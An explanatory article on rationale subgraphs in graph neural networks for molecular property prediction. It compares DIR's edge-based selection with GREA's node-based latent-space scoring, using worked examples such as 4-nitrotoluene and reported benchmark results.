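# Rationale subgraphs for graph neural networks: selecting nodes or selecting edges, and which gives coherent explanations

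## What is a rationale subgraph, and when is it coherent?

A rationale subgraph is the part of a graph that a graph neural network identifies as the basis of its prediction. In chemistry, the graph is usually a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the network predicts a property of the whole molecule, such as its toxicity or solubility. If a network classifies a compound as likely to cause mutations, its rationale might be a group of three atoms, which a chemist can compare with the literature on mutagens. This comparison is useful because networks can rely on accidental patterns in their training data. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced a model called DIR, describes networks that use such patterns as shortcuts and build their rationales from them.

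DIR scores the bonds of a molecule and builds its rationale from the highest-scoring ones. A later model, GREA, scores the atoms instead. *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced GREA and reported that its rationales were more coherent than those of DIR, in which quite a few of the selected bonds were far apart. The paper attributed this scatter to DIR's selection of edges, and GREA's coherence to its scoring of nodes with vectors that already include information about each atom's context.

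### A molecule as a graph

4-Nitrotoluene is small enough to work through by hand. Without hydrogens, which molecular graphs commonly omit, it has ten atoms and ten bonds. Six carbons, C1 to C6, form a ring. A nitrogen (N) is bonded to C1 and to two oxygens, Oa and Ob. A methyl carbon, C7, is bonded to C4, on the opposite side of the ring from C1.

```
Oa        C2 — C3
  \      /      \
   N — C1        C4 — C7
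  /      \      /
Ob        C6 — C5
```

Each atom and each bond starts with a short list of numbers, called its features. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists the usual features as element, number of bonded neighbours, hybridization and aromaticity for an atom, and order (single, double and so on) and stereochemistry for a bond. This kind of graph records which atoms are bonded to which, but not the different shapes the molecule can take in space.

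### Message passing and readout

A graph neural network turns these features into a prediction in two phases. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) and showed that at least eight earlier models fitted it. It remains the common framework, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) uses it throughout.

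In the first phase, message passing, every atom v has a vector h, which at the start holds just its features. In each round the network computes a message to v from every bonded neighbour w, using the vectors of both atoms and the features e of the bond between them. It adds these messages up and combines the sum with the old vector of v to get the new one:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\; \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})\Big)$$

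Here N(v) is the set of neighbours of v, M computes a message, and U computes the updated vector. The network learns both functions in training, and they may differ from round to round. All atoms update at the same time.

After one round, the nitrogen's vector depends on C1, Oa and Ob. By then C1 has received messages from C2 and C6, so the second round brings in those two carbons, and the third adds C3 and C5. *DGL-LifeSci* (2021), which describes a software toolkit for such models, gives the general rule that k rounds gather information from everything within k bonds. After three rounds the nitrogen's vector depends on eight of the ten atoms, all but C4 and C7, and after five rounds it depends on the whole molecule. A vector labelled "nitrogen" therefore describes the nitrogen in its surroundings, which is easy to forget when looking at a picture with a few coloured atoms.

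In the second phase, the readout, the network combines the final atom vectors into one vector for the whole molecule, often by adding or averaging them, so that the order in which a file lists the atoms makes no difference. A small final network then maps this vector to the prediction, for example the probability that the compound is mutagenic. The space of all these vectors, for atoms and for whole graphs, is called the latent space.

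Gilmer and colleagues treated each bond as two directed edges, one in each direction, and many programs store molecules the same way. Liu and colleagues list an average of 37.3 nodes and 82.1 edges for the polymers in their oxygen-permeability dataset, which comes to about 41 bonds each. 4-Nitrotoluene would have 20 edges counted this way. The counts below are of bonds.

### Rationale and environment

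A rationale model splits the input graph into the rationale and everything else, which Liu and colleagues call the environment. If the rationale of 4-nitrotoluene is the nitrogen and its two oxygens, the environment is the ring and the methyl carbon. When a model divides up bonds instead of atoms, the two parts can share an atom. For example, if the bond N–Oa is in the rationale and N–Ob is in the environment, the nitrogen belongs to both parts.

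Liu and colleagues define the rationale as the causal subgraph for the property, and the environment as the part of the graph with no causal relation to that property. A trained model outputs the subgraph it has learned to select, which may not be the rationale in this sense. Showing that the selected subgraph causes the property, or even that it drives the prediction, requires separate evidence.

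One source of such evidence is a known rationale, a substructure that determines the label by construction or by chemical convention. For mutagenicity the conventional choice is the nitro group, NO2, which 4-nitrotoluene carries on C1. Researchers draw its boundary differently. *L2XGNN* (2022) treats the nitro group and the benzene ring together as the telltale pattern in MUTAG, a standard mutagenicity dataset, and reports that the pattern has around 9 edges in graphs that average 20. In 4-nitrotoluene it would include nine of the ten bonds, all but the one to the methyl carbon, and a rationale that large would explain very little. For a molecule of this size, the narrower version is more useful. It contains only the nitrogen, the two oxygens and the two bonds between them.

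The convention is a rule of thumb for a class of compounds, and 4-nitrotoluene fits it poorly. The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) ran the Ames test on it, which counts the bacterial colonies that can grow only after a mutation. NTP's summary of the data, *G06*, reports negative results in all four bacterial strains, with and without added liver enzymes. In one strain, plates without enzymes averaged 154 colonies with the solvent alone, 177 with 333 micrograms of the compound, and 2,263 with sodium azide, a known mutagen. Some tests on mammalian cells were positive. A benchmark would mark the nitro group as the "right answer" for this molecule, but that is a weaker claim than saying the group makes this molecule a mutagen.

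### Explaining afterwards or building the rationale in

Many methods look for the important subgraph only once training is over. The network stays fixed, and a separate procedure searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. *RISE* (2025), a paper on explaining three-dimensional molecular graphs, writes this as a minimisation:

$$G_S^* = \arg\min_{G_S \subseteq G} \mathcal{L}(Y; \Phi(G_S)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |G_S| \le B$$

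Φ is the trained network, Y is the target, and the loss 𝓛 is large when the network's output on the subgraph is far from Y. The budget B caps the size of the subgraph. Without this cap, the whole molecule would be an optimal solution, but it wouldn't show which parts matter to the prediction.

DIR and GREA instead build the rationale into the model. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of this type as an extractor q, which picks a subgraph of the input G, followed by a classifier f, which predicts from that subgraph. The full model is g(G) = f(q(G)), and training uses the prediction error to update both modules. *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls this built-in approach "rationalization" and contrasts it with explanation after the fact.

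A built-in rationale is appealing because it helps produce the prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation is made for a network that has already been trained. How much this guarantees depends on what the extractor passes to the classifier. If the classifier receives only the subgraph and runs message passing on it from scratch (re-encoding), information from outside the rationale can reach it only through the choice of subgraph. If it receives atom vectors computed on the full molecule, those vectors also contain information about the surrounding atoms, including atoms outside the rationale.

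### Masks

The extractor outputs a mask, which is a score for every node or every edge. In a hard mask, every score is 0 or 1, so each atom or bond is either in the rationale or out of it. Hard masks are difficult to train because training relies on how the loss changes when the network's parameters change slightly, and a score that can only jump from 0 to 1 doesn't produce small changes in the loss. *RISE* explains that existing methods therefore relax the mask to a soft one, with scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

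A soft mask does not by itself define a subgraph. If the nitrogen has a score of 0.9, a model can count nine-tenths of the atom's vector towards the rationale and one-tenth towards the environment, without assigning the atom wholly to either. Drawing the rationale requires cutting the scores, either at a threshold or by keeping the k highest, so the picture depends on the cut as well as on the model.

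### What a set of edges gives, and what a set of nodes gives

*EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for explaining trained networks, formally defines the two kinds of subgraph. An edge-induced subgraph consists of a chosen set of edges (bonds) and the atoms at their ends. A node-induced subgraph consists of a chosen set of nodes (atoms) and every bond in the original molecule that joins two of them.

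Selecting nodes and selecting edges often give the same subgraph. For example, selecting the atoms N, Oa and Ob gives the same result as selecting the two N–O bonds. But selecting the ring's six carbons always brings in all six ring bonds, while an edge selection can include only five and leave an open chain through the same atoms. Lu and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage of selecting edges, since selecting nodes cannot produce some subgraphs.

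They also point out that selected nodes may have no selected neighbour. Selecting Oa, Ob and C7, for example, gives three isolated atoms. Selecting edges never leaves an isolated atom, because each selected bond includes both of its atoms, but it can leave bonds that are not connected to each other. N–Oa, C2–C3 and C4–C7 form a valid edge-induced subgraph with three separate parts.

### Measuring coherence

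Liu and colleagues' evidence for coherence consists of drawings of three polymers, with boxes around the scattered bonds and around the atoms that hold together. Comparing methods over many molecules requires numerical measures. The simplest is the number of pieces, where a piece is a set of atoms joined to one another by selected bonds and to no other selected atom (a connected component). A second measure, the share of the rationale's atoms in the largest piece, distinguishes one large piece with a stray atom from an even scatter, which is a worse failure. A third, chemical measure is whether each functional group, such as the nitro group, is wholly inside the rationale, broken by its boundary, or absent.

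The table gives these measures for five selections from 4-nitrotoluene. It also gives the share of pieces that contain at least one bond, which Lu and colleagues define as the "intuitiveness" of an explanation.

| Selected | Atoms | Bonds | Pieces | Atoms in largest piece | Pieces with a bond | Nitro group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms N, Oa, Ob | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | whole |
| Bonds N–Oa, C2–C3, C4–C7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | broken |
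| Atoms N, Oa, C2, C3, C4, C7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | broken |
| Atoms Oa, Ob, C7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | broken |
| Atoms C1, C2, C3, C4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | absent |

The second and third rows contain the same six atoms. These atoms form three pieces when bonds are selected but two when atoms are selected, because the node-induced subgraph also includes the bond C3–C4. Part of any difference in coherence between the two approaches may therefore come from how the subgraph is defined rather than from what the networks learn.

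The measure that Lu and colleagues use gives a perfect score to the three scattered bonds in the second row, because it detects isolated atoms but not isolated bonds. They prove that edge-induced subgraphs never score below node-induced ones on this measure, which follows directly from the definition, since every piece of an edge-induced subgraph contains a bond. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about edges partly because Liu and colleagues were objecting to isolated bonds, which this measure does not detect.

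A fair comparison also requires rationales of equal size, because a rationale that covers the whole molecule is always in one piece. Selecting the "top three" gives three atoms when a method selects nodes, but up to six when it selects edges. The cutoff applied to a soft mask also affects coherence. Suppose a model gives N a score of 0.9, Oa 0.8, C7 0.7, Ob 0.6 and every other atom less than 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The top two atoms form one piece, but the nitro group is broken. The top three form two pieces, and the nitro group is still broken. The top four also form two pieces, but the nitro group is whole.

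### Connected, chemically meaningful, faithful

A connected rationale can be chemically meaningless. The one in the last row of the table is an arc of a benzene ring, which is not a functional group. A meaningful rationale can also be disconnected. Lu and colleagues give the example of p-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with nitro groups at opposite ends. If the task is to detect nitro groups, the natural rationale is both complete groups, which form two separate pieces. Connecting them would require adding ring carbons that are irrelevant to the task. *L2XGNN* argues for connected subgraphs because connected atoms are expected to form chemical groups. That is sensible for a single group, but it gives no reason to expect only one group per molecule.

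Faithfulness concerns the network rather than the molecule. Azzolin and colleagues call a rationale faithful when it is both sufficient, meaning that changes to the rest of the graph don't alter the prediction, and necessary, meaning that changes to the rationale do. A rationale can be connected and chemically correct but still unfaithful. For example, a network with five rounds of message passing might be trained on data in which mutagens happened to carry a methyl group opposite the nitro group. Its rationale for 4-nitrotoluene could be N, Oa and Ob, which are connected and match the textbook explanation, while its prediction depended on the methyl carbon, C7, whose features reached the nitrogen's vector in the fifth round.

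## How does a model select edges to form a rationale?

The most direct way to select edges is to learn one number for each of them. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, did this for networks that were already trained. Their method, also called GNNExplainer, explains one prediction at a time. It keeps the trained network Φ fixed and gives every edge a free parameter M. A sigmoid function σ turns each parameter into a score between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the adjacency matrix A (1 where two nodes share an edge, 0 elsewhere) by these scores. Gradient descent then adjusts M so that the network's original prediction y stays probable on the masked graph:

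$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

X holds the node features, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the mask's total size and another that pushes each score towards 0 or 1. They then discard the low-scoring edges.

The selected edges need not form a connected subgraph. If a network classifies a single node, an edge with no path to that node can't affect the prediction, so the explanation tends to be connected. This constraint doesn't apply in graph classification, because the readout combines all the nodes. Ying and colleagues therefore keep only the largest connected component when they explain graph classifications. This step would discard one of the two nitro groups in p-dinitrobenzene.

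Using a mask also requires defining what it means to remove an edge. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting an edge, after which the network recomputes everything that depends on the number of neighbours, from silencing only the message that the edge carries. Suppose a network averages incoming messages, and a mask removes both N–O bonds of 4-nitrotoluene. Deleting the bonds raises the weight of the message from C1 to the nitrogen from 1/3 to 1, while silencing them leaves it at 1/3. The two operations are equivalent for networks that add up unweighted messages. A widely used implementation of GNNExplainer silences messages. When Di Mauro and colleagues evaluated its rankings both ways, on 11 combinations of dataset and network where the choice could matter, the scores differed in seven.

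### Shortcuts and the causal picture

GNNExplainer describes a network along with any shortcuts it uses, while DIR trains a network to avoid them. DIR is tested on Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 synthetic graphs, each of which joins a base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a small motif (a cycle, house or crane). The label is the type of motif, so the motif is the known rationale. Each motif has a usual base: trees for cycles, ladders for houses and wheels for cranes. A parameter b sets the share of training graphs in which the motif has its usual base, and the other two bases split the remainder equally. At b = 1/3, base and motif are independent. At b = 0.9, a network that recognised only the bases would get 90% of the training labels right. The test set pairs bases and motifs at random, so the same network would be right only a third of the time.

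*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* generalises this picture. A graph G consists of a causal part C, which determines the label Y, and a non-causal part S. The two parts may be independent, C may influence S, or both may have a common cause. In the last two cases S can predict Y without affecting it. For example, chemists might have attached an active group mostly to one scaffold, which would make the scaffold look active too. The defining condition is that S gives no further information about the label once C is known:

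$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C$$

The relation between C and the label Y should then hold in every dataset, while the relation between S and Y depends on how the data were collected. DIR looks for a subgraph whose relation to the label stays the same when the rest of the graph changes.

### Scoring the bonds and splitting the molecule

A first graph neural network runs message passing on the whole molecule and produces a vector z for every atom. DIR scores the bond between atoms i and j by the dot product of their vectors:

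$$M_{ij} = \sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$$

The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. With invented vectors of (2, 0) for N, (1.5, 0) for Oa and (−1, 1) for C1, the bond N–Oa scores σ(3) = 0.95 and N–C1 scores σ(−2) = 0.12. DIR trains its scoring network once and can apply it to any molecule, whereas GNNExplainer would have to fit new parameters to each one.

DIR then ranks all the bonds in the molecule together and puts the top K = r × |E| into the rationale, where |E| is the number of bonds and r is a fixed ratio. The remaining bonds form the environment, and each part includes the atoms at the ends of its bonds. With r = 0.25, 4-nitrotoluene's ten bonds give K = 2.5, which rounds up to three. The selected bonds don't have to be connected, so DIR can select N–Oa, C2–C3 and C4–C7 as well as three bonds that meet at the nitrogen.

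A second network encodes the rationale and pools its atom vectors into one graph vector. A classifier then computes class scores, ŷ_c, from that vector. The second network also encodes the environment separately, and another classifier computes ŷ_s from that encoding.

How separate the two parts are depends on the implementation. The GOOD benchmark, which tests graph networks on data that differ from their training data, includes a version of DIR adapted from its released code. In this version, the second network starts from the atom vectors that the first network computed on the whole molecule after two rounds of message passing. These vectors already contain information from outside the rationale, so the separation is weaker than if the second network re-encoded the subgraph from its original features. The DIR paper's formula, GNN₂(c̃), where c̃ is the selected rationale, could describe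 either procedure.

The GOOD version also replaces the dot product with a linear layer applied to the two atoms' concatenated vectors. The score is then the sum of one number for the atom that sends the message and one for the atom that receives it. Each bond is stored as two directed edges, which a dot product would score equally. The linear layer can score them differently, so the model may select one direction and drop the other. The selected edges keep their scores as weights on the messages, so the prediction error can still train the scoring network despite the hard cut.

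### Changing the environment during training

To imitate datasets with different shortcuts, DIR pairs each rationale with environments from other graphs and keeps the label of the rationale's own graph. In a batch of B graphs, it combines every rationale with every environment, which gives B² pairs. It does not assemble new molecules for this. It combines the two lists of class scores:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_c \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_s)$$

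Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rationale for a graph with a house motif gives scores of 1 for cycle, 2 for house and 1 for crane. A ladder environment, which usually accompanies houses, gives −2, 2 and −2. The joint scores are about 0.12, 1.76 and 0.12, and the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "house") is 0.33. With a wheel environment, which gives −2, −2 and 2, the joint scores are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.88, and the loss is 1.33. Examples that the shortcut already gets right therefore have less influence on training than those where it fails.

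A separate loss trains the environment's classifier and updates nothing else. DIR also blocks the joint loss from changing the environment's prediction. After training, DIR discards the environment branch and predicts from ŷ_c alone.

The main objective combines the average loss across environments with its variance:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_s[R_s]$$

R_s is the loss when every rationale in the batch has the same environment s. If two environments gave losses of 0.33 and 1.33, the mean would be 0.83 and the variance 0.25. The variance is multiplied by λ, which differs widely between datasets. On Spurious-Motif λ is 0.01, which would add 0.0025 to the loss in this example. On Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences turned into graphs, λ is 100, which would add 25. The paper reports that test performance falls sharply on all datasets when λ is too large.

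### What the theory assumes, and why the size is fixed

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* proves that a model using the true C satisfies this objective, provided that S does not cause C. If exactly one subgraph has the required property, the objective also identifies it. The proof assumes that such a subgraph exists in every graph and suffices to predict the label in every dataset. For molecules, the paper suggests functional groups as C and carbon structures as S, but a functional group alone may not determine the label. 4-Nitrotoluene has the nitro group but tested negative in the Ames test, so any C that determined the label would have to include more than that group.

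The proof is also about the true C and S, while training has only the model's current guess at them. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, show what happens when the guess is backwards. In their example, the causal part agrees with the label in 75% of graphs and the shortcut in 85%. A model that mistakes the shortcut for the rationale keeps the shortcut paired with its label and swaps the causal part at random. In the resulting pairs, the shortcut still agrees with the label 85% of the time, but the causal part's agreement falls to 50%, which is chance, so the procedure widens the shortcut's advantage. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can separate the two parts if the shortcut has the same relation to the label throughout the training data.

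An early mistake in selecting edges may be hard to undo. In DIR's training curves, the rationales halfway through training closely resembled those at the end, and later training mostly improved the classifier.

As with post-hoc explanations, the objective alone does not limit the rationale's size, because it does not favor C over a larger subgraph that contains it. The paper favors the smallest candidate, but finding it is NP-hard, with a worst-case running time that grows exponentially, so DIR fixes the ratio r in advance. It uses 0.25 on Spurious-Motif, 0.6 on Graph-SST2, and 0.8 on both Molhiv (the HIV molecules) and MNIST-75sp, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs.

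A fixed ratio makes the rationale grow with the graph. Training graphs in Spurious-Motif average 35 edges, so a rationale has about nine. Test graphs average 131 edges, many of which belong to much larger bases, so a rationale has about 33. A house still has six edges, so even with a perfect ranking, the other 27 would come from the base.

At r = 0.8, the rationale contains most of the molecule. Molhiv's graphs average about 27 bonds, and DIR would keep about 22 of them. In 4-nitrotoluene it would keep eight of the ten bonds, and those eight can never form more than two pieces. Such a rationale would look fairly coherent regardless of what the network had learned, and it would do little to narrow down the cause of the prediction.

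### How DIR did in its own tests

The original experiments used 9,000 Spurious-Motif graphs for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing, and repeated each run at least five times. The table gives accuracy in per cent and Precision@5, the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif. "Ordinary training" minimises the average prediction error without selecting a rationale. "Attention" is a network that learns edge weights during ordinary training, and GNNExplainer explains the ordinarily trained models.

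| Bias b | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: DIR with λ = 0 | Accuracy: DIR | Precision@5: attention | Precision@5: GNNExplainer | Precision@5: DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (balanced) | 42.99 | 45.87 | 47.03 | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 39.69 | 43.81 | 45.50 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.255 |
| 0.7 | 38.93 | 42.69 | 43.36 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.247 |
| 0.9 | 33.61 | 37.12 | 39.87 | 0.134 | 0.066 | 0.192 |

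DIR was more accurate than every baseline in the paper at every level of bias. Without the variance term (λ = 0), it beat ordinary training by 3.6 percentage points on average, and adding the term gained another 1.6. On this dataset, swapping environments and the split architecture together therefore seem to matter more than the variance term, which penalizes unequal losses.

DIR's accuracy and precision are both low in absolute terms. Chance accuracy is 33% with three classes, and DIR reached only 47% even without bias, partly because the test graphs are much larger than the training graphs. A Precision@5 of 0.257 means that about 1.3 of the top five edges lie in the motif on average, and at b = 0.9 this falls to about one. Five edges chosen at random would score about 0.17 on an average training graph with a house and about 0.05 on an average test graph. The validation set used to decide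 when to stop training also had no spurious correlation, which helped DIR, but such a set might not be available in a real application.

GNNExplainer may still be explaining the network faithfully when its score falls to 0.066. The network was close to chance on the test set, probably because it had learned to recognise bases, and in that case a faithful explanation would highlight the base. The paper interprets the low score as a sign that networks learn from biased data. In the balanced case, GNNExplainer and DIR score nearly the same.

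Later work is less favourable to DIR when the bias is strong. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DIR's edge AUC, the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random other edge. It is about 78% at b = 0.5 and 0.7, but 49% at b = 0.9, which is no better than chance. The paper's own method, which feeds a model's edge scores back into it for another round of scoring, reaches about 80% at b = 0.9. Cai and colleagues still count Spurious-Motif among the most challenging benchmarks of its kind, and no method in their comparison exceeds 45% accuracy at b = 0.9.

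Molhiv contains about 41,000 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV replication. The measure of prediction is AUC, the probability that a random active molecule ranks above a random inactive one. DIR scored 77.05 and ordinary training scored 76.20. The difference of 0.85 is smaller than the standard error of the ordinary result (1.14), so it is weak evidence of an improvement. Molhiv has no known rationales, and the experiment did not test whether the selected bonds made chemical sense.

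The classifiers trained on the environments alone are another check on the split. On Molhiv their AUC was 51.13, close to the 50 expected by chance, though an environment with only a fifth of the bonds gives a classifier little information. On Graph-SST2 they reached 81.14% accuracy, against 83.29% for the rationales. The discarded environments there were almost as predictive as the rationales, even on test data, which is hard to reconcile with a clean separation into causal and non-causal parts.

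### Concessions in the paper, and connectedness

Appendix G of the paper describes several limits of DIR. The stored environments contain only patterns from the training set, so DIR may fail on a shortcut absent from that set, such as a star-shaped base. The appendix suggests perturbing the features of stored environments, adding likely patterns from outside knowledge, or matching test graphs against rationales from training. It also suggests that a more expressive scoring network could find causal features better, and notes that the implementation already adds shortest-path distances to the node features.

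A deeper limit is that some graphs can't be divided into C and S at all. In the paper's example, each graph contains several motifs of one type, and the spurious feature is their arrangement in a line or a ring. Cutting the graph to break up the arrangement may also destroy part of the motifs. A chemical property that depends on where two groups are attached to a ring would pose a related difficulty, since neither group alone contains that information.

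These limits do not include connectedness. DIR's objective contains the prediction loss, its variance and a separate loss for the environment's classifier, and none of these depends directly on whether the selected bonds are adjacent. Unlike GNNExplainer, DIR has no later step that keeps only the largest connected component. Its experiments did not measure connectedness, and its drawings of rationales show sentences and synthetic motifs, not molecules. When Liu and colleagues used DIR as the baseline in their drawings of polymers, they therefore tested it on connectedness, which its training had not rewarded.

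## How does a model select nodes in latent space?

GREA's training does not reward connectedness either. Liu and colleagues designed the model for small datasets, such as their oxygen-permeability data on only 595 polymers. A rationale model must learn from these few examples both which atoms matter and how they determine the property. GREA creates extra training examples by combining each molecule's rationale with the environments of other molecules. DIR does something similar, but GREA combines them as vectors and never cuts the molecule.

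### Scoring the atoms

Two graph neural networks process the same whole molecule. The first, GNN₁, passes its atom vectors to a small network, MLP₁ (a multilayer perceptron), which gives each atom a score:

$$m = \sigma(\text{MLP}_1(\text{GNN}_1(g)))$$

Here g is the molecule, and the score m_v lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues interpret it as the probability that atom v belongs to the rationale. The second network, GNN₂, computes a separate set of atom vectors, H. GREA then forms one vector for the rationale and one for the environment:

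$$h^{(r)} = \sum_v m_v H_v, \qquad h^{(e)} = \sum_v (1 - m_v)\, H_v$$

Every atom contributes to both vectors, in proportions that its score determines.

The two networks can differ in depth. *Superior polymeric gas separation membrane designed by explainable graph machine learning* (Xu, Suleiman and colleagues, 2024) applies GREA to membranes, using two rounds of message passing for the scores and five for the vectors. In 4-nitrotoluene, the nitrogen's score would then depend on six of the ten atoms and its vector on all ten. On several datasets, including all the polymer ones, Liu and colleagues also add a virtual node linked to every atom, so information can travel between any two atoms in two rounds.

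Ethanol has three non-hydrogen atoms, so the whole calculation fits in a table. The scores and the length-two vectors are invented.

| Atom | Score m | Vector H | Share in rationale | Share in environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ carbon | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
| CH₂ carbon | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Oxygen | 0.9 | (0, 3) | (0, 2.7) | (0, 0.3) |
| Sum | 1.5 | (3, 4) | (0.7, 3.2) | (2.3, 0.8) |

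The rationale and environment vectors add up to (3, 4), which is what an ordinary network would get by summing its atom vectors. The sum is the same for any mask, so the scores matter only when GREA drops the environment or replaces it with another molecule's.

### Removing and replacing the environment

In environment removal, a final network, MLP₂, predicts the label from the rationale vector alone. GREA also makes its predictions this way after training. In environment replacement, the rationale of molecule i receives the environment of another molecule j from the same batch, and MLP₂ must still predict the label of i:

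$$h_{(i,j)} = h_i^{(r)} + h_j^{(e)} \;\rightarrow\; y_i$$

Suppose ethanol's label is 3, and one predictor outputs the second number in the vector. From the rationale (0.7, 3.2) it predicts 3.2, a squared error of 0.04. A second predictor adds the two numbers and subtracts 0.7, which also gives 3.2, so both have the same error under environment removal. If another molecule supplies an environment of (4, 0.5), the combined vector is (4.7, 3.7). The first predictor then gives 3.7, with an error of 0.49, while the second gives 7.7, with an error of 22.09. The first has a much lower error under replacement because it ignores the number that varies most between environments. Its remaining error comes mostly from the 0.5 in the borrowed environment. Training can reduce this error by raising the scores of the atoms that contribute the 0.5, which moves them into the other molecule's rationale.

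A batch of B molecules provides B − 1 replacement environments for each rationale. With 256 molecules, that makes 65,280 combinations, each of which requires one vector addition and a pass through MLP₂. Joining molecular fragments would be much harder, since a program would have to decide which atoms to bond and check that the result was chemically valid. Adding vectors avoids both steps, although the combined vector may not correspond to any possible molecule. Liu and colleagues add the two vectors by default, but averaging or concatenating them worked better on some datasets.

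Replacement assumes that the label depends only on the rationale. *Rationalizing Graph Neural Networks with Data Augmentation* (Liu, Inae and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the GREA paper, suggests that a molecule's scaffold (its core structure) often serves as the rationale. The DIR paper instead suggests that functional groups are the cause and carbon structures are non-causal. Either could be right for a given property, but some properties depend on both the scaffold and its attached groups. For those properties, changing the environment should change the label, so replacement trains the model on wrong labels.

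### The losses and the size penalty

GREA's training uses three terms. The loss ℓ is squared error for a numerical property and cross-entropy for a class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rem}} = \ell\big(y_i, \hat{y}_i^{(r)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \operatorname{mean}_j\, \ell\big(y_i, \hat{y}_{(i,j)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_v m_v - \gamma\Big|$$

The first two terms are the prediction errors after removal and replacement. The third penalises the difference between the average score over the N atoms and a target γ. In the ethanol example the average is 0.5, so a target of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.1.

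Without the penalty, GREA could give every atom a score of 1. All environment vectors would then be zero, replacement would change nothing, and the model would be an ordinary graph neural network whose rationale was the whole molecule. The penalty prevents this, but it constrains only the average score. If γ is 0.5, a score of 0.5 for every atom satisfies it. Environment removal does little to prevent such uniform scores, because the rationale vector is then half the vector of the whole molecule, and MLP₂ can learn to rescale it. Replacement discourages them, because it would mix half of another molecule's vector into every combined example.

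DIR keeps a fixed share of the bonds in every molecule, whereas GREA lets a molecule deviate from γ with a penalty. Liu and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.05 to 0.8 and report that accuracy on two polymer datasets was not sensitive to it over a wide range. This makes GREA easier to tune, but it also makes accuracy of little use for deciding how large the rationale should be.

Training alternates between two parts of the model. For one or two epochs (passes through the training data), it updates the separator, GNN₁ and MLP₁, to minimise

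$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rem}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where α and β are weights. For the next two or three epochs, it updates the predictor, GNN₂ and MLP₂, on the same sum without the size penalty. That penalty depends only on the scores, so it could not affect the predictor anyway.

Because the mask is soft, every atom's score affects the loss directly. A small increase in m_v moves a little of H_v from the environment to the rationale, even when the score is low. In DIR, a bond outside the top K affects only the environment's prediction, which the joint loss cannot change. The bond's score can still shift as the scoring network learns from other bonds, but it receives no direct signal. This may make early mistakes easier to correct in GREA than in DIR.

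### Why training is faster

On the HIV molecules, DIR's training time per batch rose significantly with the number of molecules in the batch, and GREA took much less time. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GREA's use of latent space. GREA runs GNN₂ once on each uncut molecule, then weights the result to obtain both the rationale and the environment. DIR has to build these as separate graphs and encode each one.

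Re-encoding probably explains only part of the timing difference. DIR's rationale and environment together contain each bond once, so encoding both requires about as many messages as encoding the whole molecule. DIR also ranks the bonds, builds the subgraphs and computes the joint losses, and the experiment compared complete models without timing each step separately.

The 2024 paper includes a more controlled test on a different task, predicting the topic of each paper in a citation network. Liu and colleagues compared separating and replacing environments in latent space with doing so in the graph itself, using one extra environment for each rationale.

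| Dataset | Seconds: latent space | Seconds: graph | Accuracy: latent space | Accuracy: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.22 | 2.93 | 83.95% | 66.56% |
| CiteSeer | 3.23 | 3.84 | 72.24% | 62.82% |
| PubMed | 3.94 | 4.44 | 81.60% | 73.24% |

Working in latent space saved between 11% and 24% of the time, and the gain in accuracy was more striking. Citation networks are a special case, however, because the papers are nodes in a single graph and can share neighbours. Removing one paper's neighbours can therefore disrupt the predictions for others, which doesn't happen between separate molecules.

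### From scores to a picture

GREA's mask is soft, so drawing its rationale requires a cutoff. Liu and colleagues do not state the cutoff they used for the polymer drawings in their 2022 paper, and the instructions they released with their code cover only training.

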